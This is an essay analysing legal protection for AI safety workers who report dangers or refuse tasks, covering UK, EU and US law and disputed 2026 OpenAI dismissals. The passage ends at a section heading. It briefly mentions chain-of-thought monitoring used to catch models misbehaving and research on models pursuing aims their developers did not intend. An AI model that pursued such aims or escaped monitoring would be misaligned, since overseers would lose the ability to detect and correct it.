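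British law protects reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The simplest route is to tell her employer, and the Act does not exclude reports she makes as part of her job. A report still counts as a disclosure if the recipient already knows the information.

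The word "likely" is difficult to apply to AI risk. In Kraus v Penson (2004), an employment appeal tribunal took it to mean probable, or more probable than not, though that case concerned a legal obligation rather than a danger. On that reading, a tester who put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% could not call it likely. She might still argue that releasing the model would probably endanger people, even if it probably wouldn't kill them.

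To report outside the company, she would normally go to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information is substantially true. The UK has no single AI regulator, so she would have to find a body whose remit plausibly included the pathogen. The Act also protects wider disclosure of exceptionally serious failures, but only if it was reasonable to disclose them that way.

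### The federal bill

No federal statute gives general protection to private-sector AI workers who report dangers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would do so. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Two California representatives, one from each party, introduced a companion bill in the House.

S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business that works with AI. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of the following:

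- a security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the last of these, the violation is the failure to respond, not the danger itself. When the evaluator first tells her manager about the pathogen, the company hasn't had time to respond, so its lawyers could argue that she reported no violation. Her message to the regulator three weeks later fits the definition much better. A court might read the bill broadly, since otherwise a company could safely fire a tester on the day she reported her finding. But the sponsors could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself and adding California's words about job duties.

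A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, under burden-of-proof rules borrowed from an aviation statute. If the department took more than 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Doubling back pay matters a good deal at AI companies, but the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. An engineer on the $557,000 package from the earlier example receives 43–56% of it in cash, or about $240,000 to $312,000 a year. If she were out of work for a year, she would receive $480,000 to $624,000 before interest if back pay covered only cash, or $1.11 million if it included equity at a constant value. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let her recover lost equity, but they want legislators to write it into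 the law.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. The bill then made little progress, so in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. S. 1792 already covered independent contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors.

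The Great American AI Act, a rival proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals and praise the draft only "to an extent". The sponsors have since split the draft into 11 bills and moved its rules for the most powerful systems into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

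The draft could also remove protection that workers already have. It would override state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state laws that apply generally. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive because they apply to all industries. SB 53's worker provisions are at greater risk of being overridden because they apply only to frontier developers. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

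In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Later that month Grassley tried and failed to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and there is no sign that Congress had passed it by early December.

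The defence bill was the other route. The House passed its version, but on 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The Senate had not begun debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Negotiators could still add Grassley's whistleblower text to a compromise version, but it was competing with rules on chip exports that lawmakers were also trying to attach.

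Any bill this Congress hasn't enacted expires when it ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters of S. 1792 would then have to reintroduce it under a new number and take it through committee again. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, and its new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. His plans for federal AI law include whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's bipartisan support should help, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

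### Overriding gag clauses and arbitration

A right to report protects employees much less if they can sign it away. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. British law voids any agreement to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The EU directive also forbids waivers, and it protects people who report from liability for breaking a confidentiality duty if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

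Arbitration is harder for a state to control. California tried to stop employers from requiring it as a condition of employment, but in 2023 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode the state's law. An employee with strong rights under SB 53 may therefore still have to argue her case before a private arbitrator. Congress can make an exception to its own statute, and S. 1792 would do so. The bill's ban on waivers covers agreements that require arbitration before a worker can seek relief. This could be the bill's most valuable part for someone who accepted OpenAI's arbitration terms when she applied for a job.

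### The evaluator's case under each law

Each entry in the table is for an evaluator who works where that law applies. "Probably" means that she has a good argument based on the law's wording, not that a court has decided a similar case.

| Law | Is her report to her manager protected? | Is her report to a regulator protected? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | She can't point to a violation of law |
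| California, SB 53 | Probably | Probably, if she writes to the attorney general or a federal authority | The help must be expert-level and the possible harm must reach the threshold |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | Probably, if three weeks gave the company a reasonable chance to act | The danger must be substantial and specific |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | Probably | The danger must be substantial and specific |
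| EU directive | Uncertain | Uncertain | She needs reasonable grounds to expect a breach of the AI Act |
| UK disclosure law | Probably | Uncertain | Danger must be "likely", and the regulator's remit must cover it |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Uncertain | Probably | The violation is a failure to respond to the danger |

If the same evaluator found that the company had also lied about her result in its system card, section 1102.5 would protect her in California, and the EU directive would apply much more clearly. Her legal position is therefore often strongest when she reports what the company published rather than the biological finding itself.

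### Objections to protecting danger reports

Employers can reasonably complain that "substantial and specific danger" is vaguer than a violation of law, since a company can't look up whether a 2% chance of misuse is substantial. Courts have made the phrase somewhat clearer in cases about federal employees. In a 2008 case brought by Teresa Chambers, the former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers had warned publicly that too few officers were patrolling parks and parkways, and she eventually won her job back. A pathogen warning meets the seriousness test more easily than the other two, because testers can rarely estimate likelihood or timing. Bullock and Arnold accept that S. 1792 probably wouldn't protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A tester who describes what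 the model did, for whom and with which safeguards in place has a much better claim than one who reports a general fear about where the technology is going.

Protection will probably also produce false alarms, because people report more when reporting is safer, and a reasonable belief can be wrong. If a false alarm goes to a regulator in confidence, the company faces an inquiry but doesn't lose its product. The greater risk is that officials won't be able to tell which warnings are serious. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, yet it received more than 18,000 tips in the 2023 financial year alone. An AI regulator would need specialists to sort that many tips, or good warnings would wait behind poor ones. Ganz and Koch list technical expertise among the things an agency receiving reports must have.

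None of the American statutes described here protects a leak to the press, so secrets are safer under these laws than developers sometimes suggest. One weakness of S. 1792 is that it would protect reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary widely in how well they guard sensitive material. A tester could send a member's office a summary and offer the dangerous details to an agency equipped to hold them, but the bill doesn't require this. A federal trade secrets law already gives immunity to people who disclose a secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. A warning about a danger that breaks no law doesn't clearly qualify, so a cautious lawyer might tell the tester to leave the company's technical methods out of her report.

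Another argument against new laws is that workers already have enough of them. Bullock and Arnold agree that an AI statute covering only violations would largely repeat section 1102.5 in California. Someone who discovers that an AI company has cheated the government can also use the False Claims Act, which pays successful whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. But neither law helps an evaluator whose company has stayed within the law. Adding more statutes also has a drawback for her, because each one has its own list of recipients. Under SB 53, for example, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so she might naturally send her warning there. She could lose her protection by doing so, because that office isn't on the list of outside recipients for covered employees who report a danger, and section 1102.5, which does cover reports to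 any government agency, requires a violation.

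## Telling retaliation from a legitimate dismissal

Even if a statute covers the evaluator's report, she has to show that the company fired her because of it. Few companies will admit that. They will say that her work was poor, that her team had to shrink or that she broke a rule, and sometimes they will be right.

### What a worker has to prove

A retaliation claim usually has four elements. The worker did something the law protects, such as making a protected disclosure. The employer knew about it. The employer then took harmful action against her, such as firing or demoting her. The protected act helped cause that action.

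An executive who never heard of a report can't fire someone for making it, but the second element can still be met if a resentful manager who knew of the report recommended the dismissal without mentioning it. American courts will often trace the decision back to that manager.

Most disputes are about the fourth element. Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets the rules of proof for section 1102.5. The worker must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though it needn't have been the only or main reason. The ordinary civil standard applies, so she must show that this is more likely than not.

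If the employee shows that her report contributed to her firing, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California's standard jury instructions explain that this means highly probable. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the report contributed and a 65% chance that the company would have fired her without it. She should win, because 60% meets her standard and 65% probably falls short of the company's. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

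The California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, said PPG fired him after he reported a supervisor for telling him to mis-tint slow-selling products. PPG said it fired him for poor sales. The court held that Lawson didn't have to prove that this explanation was a pretext, meaning that it wasn't the real reason. A company can therefore have a true complaint about an employee's work and still lose if the employee's report also influenced the decision and the company can't show that the complaint alone would have led to the dismissal.

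Federal law on financial fraud has a similar test, and one case under it concerned professional independence. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and regulations required him to certify that his reports gave his own views. He said that leaders of the trading desk pressed him to slant them, and UBS fired him after he complained. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that he didn't need to prove that UBS had meant to punish him, only that his complaint had contributed to the firing. In 2025 an appeals court set aside his jury verdict for the second time, because of how one jury instruction explained "contributing." S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, would use the same rules of proof.

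### California's 90-day presumption

California's SB 497, in force since January 2024, makes some retaliation cases easier to start. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts, the law presumes retaliation until the employer rebuts it.

The presumption applies to section 1102.5 only indirectly, though summaries of the law often list that section among the provisions it covers. The presumption is in a section on equal pay and in section 98.6, which forbids retaliation for several kinds of conduct, including conduct protected by the chapter of the Labor Code that begins at section 1101. That chapter contains section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53's protections for AI workers are in a separate chapter that section 98.6 doesn't mention, so an evaluator who reported a catastrophic danger but no violation would probably have to prove causation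 without the presumption.

The European Union's directive goes further. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the law presumes, with no 90-day limit, that the report was the reason, and the employer must justify its action.

### The content of a warning and the way the worker gave it

An employer can also say that it objected only to how the worker raised her concern. A British court accepted this in Kong v Gulf International Bank (2022). Kong, the bank's head of financial audit, had warned that a template agreement gave the bank too little protection. She questioned the professional awareness of the head of legal, who took offence and said she couldn't go on working with Kong. The bank fired Kong, and the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that it did so because of how she treated her colleague, not because of her warning.

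The distinction is sometimes fair, since a correct warning doesn't excuse abusing a colleague, but employers can easily misuse it. Telling a lawyer that her agreement is defective nearly always reflects on her competence, as telling a product team that its safeguards are weak reflects on theirs. If normal professional criticism counts as separate misconduct, an employer can punish almost any unwelcome finding.

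### Signs of pretext

Courts usually have to infer an employer's motive from circumstances. The most familiar is timing, since a dismissal two days after a warning looks more like retaliation than one two years later. Timing is weaker evidence for safety practitioners because they report problems so often. If someone makes one protected report a year, at a random time, an unrelated dismissal has about a 25% chance of falling within the 90 days after a report (90 ÷ 365). If she makes one every month, any dismissal will fall within 90 days of her last report. The 90-day presumption of retaliation would then always help her, even when the company had good grounds to dismiss her.

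A change in the company's stated reason for a dismissal is stronger evidence of retaliation. If the company first blames a budget cut and later alleges misconduct, at least one of those probably wasn't the real reason. But adding detail to the same accusation isn't a change of reason, and a company may start with a vague statement to protect the worker's privacy.

Unequal treatment can be even stronger evidence of retaliation. If ten people broke the same rule and the company fired only the one who had criticised the company, the breach alone doesn't explain the dismissal. The cases have to be similar, though, because a company may have good reason to fire someone for a serious breach but not for a trivial one.

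A dismissal without a written reason is suspicious mainly when the company normally gives one. At-will employers in the United States often put little in writing, and their lawyers may advise them to write less. Still, an employer that gives only a spoken reason at the time of dismissal can more easily change its account later.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni studied whether models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Tomek Korbak worked on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Before they joined OpenAI, all three had worked on an influential paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable, because people can use it to catch a model misbehaving.

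The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the months before. During the summer, staff at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

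Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and he and Korbak messaged each other on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR wasn't getting enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

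On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of leaking. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

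About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Journal first reported them.

### What OpenAI told them and what it said in public

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he said the company did not specify what he had said or when. He told the Journal that OpenAI had also mentioned "unsanctioned channels". Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property. Both men said company leaders cited the disappearing messages.

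OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it after she asked it to nearly a year earlier. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time and that staff could no longer tell what was allowed. They denied leaking to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they also denied dealing with outsiders beyond their mandate, and said they had coordinated those contacts with board members and top executives. They urged the company to keep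 its models' reasoning monitorable, honour its promise to embed outside assessors and set clear rules for working with such groups.

Korbak believed OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni called OpenAI's stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext. He thought the company had punished the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

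OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for challenging ideas, and agreed that companies must preserve monitorability. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no specifics. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

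Later in October, OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access "itself". OpenAI didn't explain the remark, which could mean that it objected to how she used the access.

### What the evidence supports about the dismissals

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated a leak, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They also agree, at least in words, that safety staff should work with outside experts. The main disagreements are these:

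| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For safety advocacy or for working with outsiders | For breaking rules on sensitive information |
| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | Never | They mishandled sensitive information, but it hasn't published what or how |
| Was using Signal misconduct? | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It hadn't approved Signal, which was one reason among several |
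| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one email by mistake and reported it | It objected to something other than the access itself |

Nobody outside the company knows what the further breach of trust was, or whether it involved all three. It is also unknown who leaked to The Information. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

The timing is suspicious because all three had recently pressed for more openness. But it also fits OpenAI's account, since the leak inquiry began after the article appeared and the dismissals came about a week after investigators looked at the phones. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about secrets. The Free Press Journal noted that a man had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive company meetings.

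OpenAI's reasons have become more detailed but haven't clearly changed. Its first statement, quoted by thezvi, mentioned rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information a week before Wang described the email allegation in public, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the allegation to answer her letter. The accounts of Korbak's case are harder to reconcile. He says the company told him privately that it was firing him over his contact with METR, while Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. Both could be true if OpenAI objected to the channel he used and not to the contact itself, but a written reason would have settled this.

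The three were all unusually outspoken, but a leak inquiry could produce that pattern without retaliation, because it looks at people who talk to outside safety researchers, and they are likely to be outspoken anyway. If one employee in ten were outspoken, three would all be outspoken only once in a thousand times, but only if they were chosen at random. 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling for slower AI development, so signing it can't easily explain why OpenAI chose Wang. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that it allowed him to say so.

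Comparing Korbak and Balesni with the others whom investigators questioned would be much more useful. If colleagues with the same Signal settings kept their jobs, OpenAI would need another explanation for firing them. If OpenAI fired everyone who had used disappearing messages with a suspected leaker, its account would be more convincing, although the rule might still be harsh.

The investigation may also have been mistaken. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quoted Balesni as saying that part of him hoped the explanation was a badly run inquiry mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. An at-will employer may legally fire someone because of its own honest mistake. But the law could treat the firings differently if investigators suspected the researchers because of their internal warnings, since the warnings would then have contributed to the firings.

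Even if the researchers are right about OpenAI's motive, they may not have a strong legal claim. Neither California statute lists METR or Greenblatt as a recipient, so firing Korbak for talking to them might be lawful. His complaints to managers are a more promising basis for a claim, but a general loss of monitorability is hard to present as a violation of law or a specific danger of catastrophe. Wang might rely on California's separate protection for political activity, because the petition she signed was addressed to the US government. The 90-day presumption applies to the chapter containing that protection, and the petition dates from July. But OpenAI could answer that hundreds of other signatories kept their jobs.

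The explanations may also differ from person to person. OpenAI fired the three at the same hour, but Wang's email access has no obvious connection with the Signal chats, so the company could be right about one person and wrong about another.

### Developments up to December

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but as members of the minority they couldn't compel any. Committees in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, could issue subpoenas.

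The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. So OpenAI hasn't ended that work outright, although former OpenAI safety researchers object to the terms.

California sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the three can't get their jobs back through this case. But documents about how managers treated internal critics could be relevant to the state's claims about the company's culture. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated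 Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI and Google

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 has some of the same features. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, cites an interview in which Aschenbrenner said he had also declined to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation.

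In that interview Aschenbrenner said he had sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had received a formal warning for it. He said the company later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. If so, the employer had named the report as a cause, which is much stronger evidence of retaliation than suspicious timing. OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his separation. A memo about a security lapse might have had no protection in 2024 unless it revealed a violation of law, but S. 1792 would probably protect one like his.

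In thezvi's view, OpenAI may have said so little in 2026 because giving Aschenbrenner a specific reason had made the company look worse. That is speculation, but it points to an unfortunate incentive for employers to be vague. Telling a worker exactly why she is losing her job is fairer to her, but it also gives her evidence she could use to challenge the dismissal.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

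A discrimination complaint is harder for outsiders to assess than a leak, because the person who complained also has a claim to privacy. A company that ignored such a complaint because the accused had opposed a product would fail the complainant. A fact-finder would want to know when the colleague first complained and whether OpenAI had fired other managers over similar findings.

The dispute over Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 was partly about whether she had resigned. When Google objected to her paper, she set conditions, including being told who had reviewed it, and said that if Google didn't meet them she would agree on a date to leave. Google rejected the conditions and ended her employment at once, saying that it accepted her resignation. It also criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. "Resigned" is a poor description when an employee offers to negotiate a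 departure and loses her job the same week, though Google could fairly say that she herself had raised the possibility of leaving.

Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, then used automated scripts to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

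Mitchell's case shows how a worker can give her employer grounds to dismiss her by trying to prove her complaint. If she keeps no records, she may have no evidence, but copying them may break a rule that her employer would enforce against anyone. The OpenAI researchers had almost the opposite problem. Automatic deletion made them look secretive and may have removed messages that could have cleared them.

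### Why outsiders can seldom decide

The public usually sees a statement from each side and almost none of the evidence behind them. The worker can speak freely about herself, unless a contract forbids it, but she may not know what the investigators found. The employer knows more, but it has to consider privacy, trade secrets and the risk of a lawsuit. Thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, accepts that the company could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for staying silent even if it was right.

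A company's refusal to give details is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a dismissal was retaliatory. She also thinks that a retaliating company would refuse to give details 90% of the time, and an innocent one 60% of the time. After the company refuses, her estimate should rise to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but a refusal shouldn't change her estimate much if innocent companies often refuse too.

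A long series of disputed dismissals at a company makes retaliation more likely, but observers can give it too much weight. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had given vague explanations many times before and expected the story to fade. If observers settle each unclear case by pointing to earlier cases that were also unclear, the series can look more conclusive than the evidence in it.

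A lawsuit can replace statements with documents and sworn testimony. Devin Kim's June 2026 suit against xAI is one of the few such disputes taken to court. But many cases settle before a judge makes any finding, as the BART engineers' case did, and an arbitration clause can move the hearing out of public view. Regulators can also struggle to get evidence. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

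### How a dismissal affects colleagues

A dismissal has a chilling effect if it makes other workers hold back reports they would otherwise have made. The effect depends on what colleagues believe about the dismissal, so even a justified dismissal can have it. If a company fires a tester for selling secrets and announces only that she "mishandled information", colleagues who remember her blunt memos may wrongly conclude that she was fired for writing them.

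Even a weak belief that reporting will lead to retaliation can keep an employee silent. An engineer with $490,000 in unvested equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it over a report faces an expected loss of 0.05 × $490,000 = $24,500. She gets no corresponding reward for reporting, and she can avoid the loss by saying nothing.

Korbak said former colleagues had told the three they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that staff would be too frightened to tell auditors the truth. Both are parties to the dispute and have a reason to stress the damage. Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had offered no comment. They may have been afraid, but they may also have trusted the decision or had no facts to add. OpenAI and Anthropic staff did speak to Axios in November about the risks of unreleased models, so the dismissals didn't silence everyone.

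Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged this kind of harm in 2020 when he told staff he was sorry that Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at Google. He did not concede that the company had wronged her.

OpenAI wants employees to be afraid of leaking model designs, and most safety researchers would agree with that. But if staff can't tell a leak from an ordinary conversation with an auditor, cautious people will avoid both. The written rules on outside contact that the researchers requested would help, whoever is right about the dismissals. The rules should cover which apps staff may use, what they may share, and who can authorise an exception. OpenAI would also need to apply them in the same way to people who defend the company.

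### What an independent fact-finder would need to see

To decide the OpenAI case, someone whom neither side had chosen alone would need access to at least the following:

- the policies on messaging apps and outside contact that applied during the summer, and evidence of how managers enforced them;
- OpenAI's authorisation for Balesni to speak with Greenblatt, and its instructions to Korbak about METR;
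- the file of the leak inquiry, including who opened it, why it named these three, and what it found about the others;
- any messages that survive on the phones or in internal channels, together with what the researchers shared;
- the logs of Wang's email access and her request to remove it;
- drafts and messages from the people who decided on the dismissals, with dates.

The date when OpenAI discovered a breach is especially important, because even a serious breach could explain the dismissal only if OpenAI knew about it before deciding. A breach discovered later can still limit what a worker recovers in court if the employer shows that it would have fired her on learning of it.

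The fact-finder would also have to interview the investigators and the three researchers separately, and should put each specific allegation to the person accused. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say nobody gave them a written explanation, so they may never have had the chance to answer the main charge. Current employees would need a guarantee that managers couldn't trace what they said back to them.

Trade secrets make fact-finding harder but don't rule it out. The fact-finder could read the disputed messages under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether they contained protected designs, whether a rule clearly forbade sending them, and whether others had done the same and kept their jobs. The report should give a separate answer for each researcher and allow for an uncertain one, because some of the Signal messages are gone and may be unrecoverable.

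## Refusing work on ethical grounds

A company can set aside an unwelcome report, but when a practitioner refuses a task, her manager has to reassign it or leave it undone. The law treats reporting and refusing separately, so a practitioner may have strong protection for making a report and none for refusing a task.

### Five ways of saying no

What an employer may fairly ask of someone who refuses depends on what she claims.

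| | What the refuser claims | What the employer may fairly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an illegal order | Nobody may do this task | Which law she means, and time to take legal advice |
| Refusing to breach a professional code | No member of the profession may do it | Which rule she means, and a second professional opinion |
| Conscientious objection | She herself should not do it | Early notice, and willingness to take other work |
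| Collective refusal | The company should not do it | A clear demand, and cover for work that keeps people safe |
| Resignation | Nothing, since she gives up the job | Whatever notice she agreed to, a handover and confidentiality |

Reassignment resolves a conscientious objection because the objector asks only not to do the work herself. It doesn't resolve an employee's claim that an order is illegal, since if she is right, a colleague would break the law in her place. She also has to explain more than a conscientious objector does, because her employer can't check the claim without knowing which law she means. An employer can plan around a pacifist without hearing her whole philosophy.

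Reassignment can also be a punishment for an employee who refuses a task on ethical grounds. It is fair if her pay, standing and prospects stay roughly the same. However, if the refused task is most of her job, the employer may have no similar post to offer. An engineer hired to train models, for example, can't expect to keep that job indefinitely while refusing to train any.

Early notice of a refusal helps both the practitioner and the employer. One designer interviewed for *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), a study of people who make data visualisations, once had misgivings about a project when it was too late to pull out, and advised being strict from the start about whom to work with. But safety practitioners often discover their reason for refusing at the end of a project, when the test results come in, so an employer can fairly ask only that they speak up promptly once they know.

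### Refusing to break the law

California's protection for refusing an illegal order began with a case about perjury. In 1959 an appeals court heard the case of Petermann, a union business agent who said the union had told him to lie under oath to a legislative committee and fired him for telling the truth. The court held that an employer may not fire even an at-will worker for refusing to commit perjury.

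In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court of California strengthened the remedy. Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Arco for 15 years. He said Arco pressed him to make independent service stations cut their petrol prices as part of an illegal price-fixing scheme, and fired him when he refused. Arco's personnel records gave the reason as "incompetence" and "unsatisfactory performance". The court assumed his account was true because it was deciding only whether his claim could proceed.

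Arco conceded that a worker in his position could sue for breach of contract. The court ruled that he could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because the duty not to fire someone for refusing to commit a crime comes from the law, not the contract. This matters to at-will employees because their contracts give them few rights and a tort claim can bring punitive damages.

Subdivision (c) of *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, rule or regulation, even if the activity isn't a crime. The section protects employees who report a violation if they had "reasonable cause to believe" it occurred, even if they turn out to be wrong, but subdivision (c) doesn't include those words. In Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019), a California appeals court held that an employee who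 refuses must show that the activity would have broken the law.

An evaluator who reasonably but wrongly believes an activity is illegal may be protected for reporting it but not for refusing to take part in it. She would be wise to report her concern first, ask for the company's legal view in writing, and refuse only if the answer doesn't satisfy her.

California's SB 53 has no clause on refusal, but it helps people who refuse by making some conduct illegal. Section 1102.5(c) should protect an employee who refuses to help a large developer break its published safety framework or make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

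### Professional codes and personal conscience

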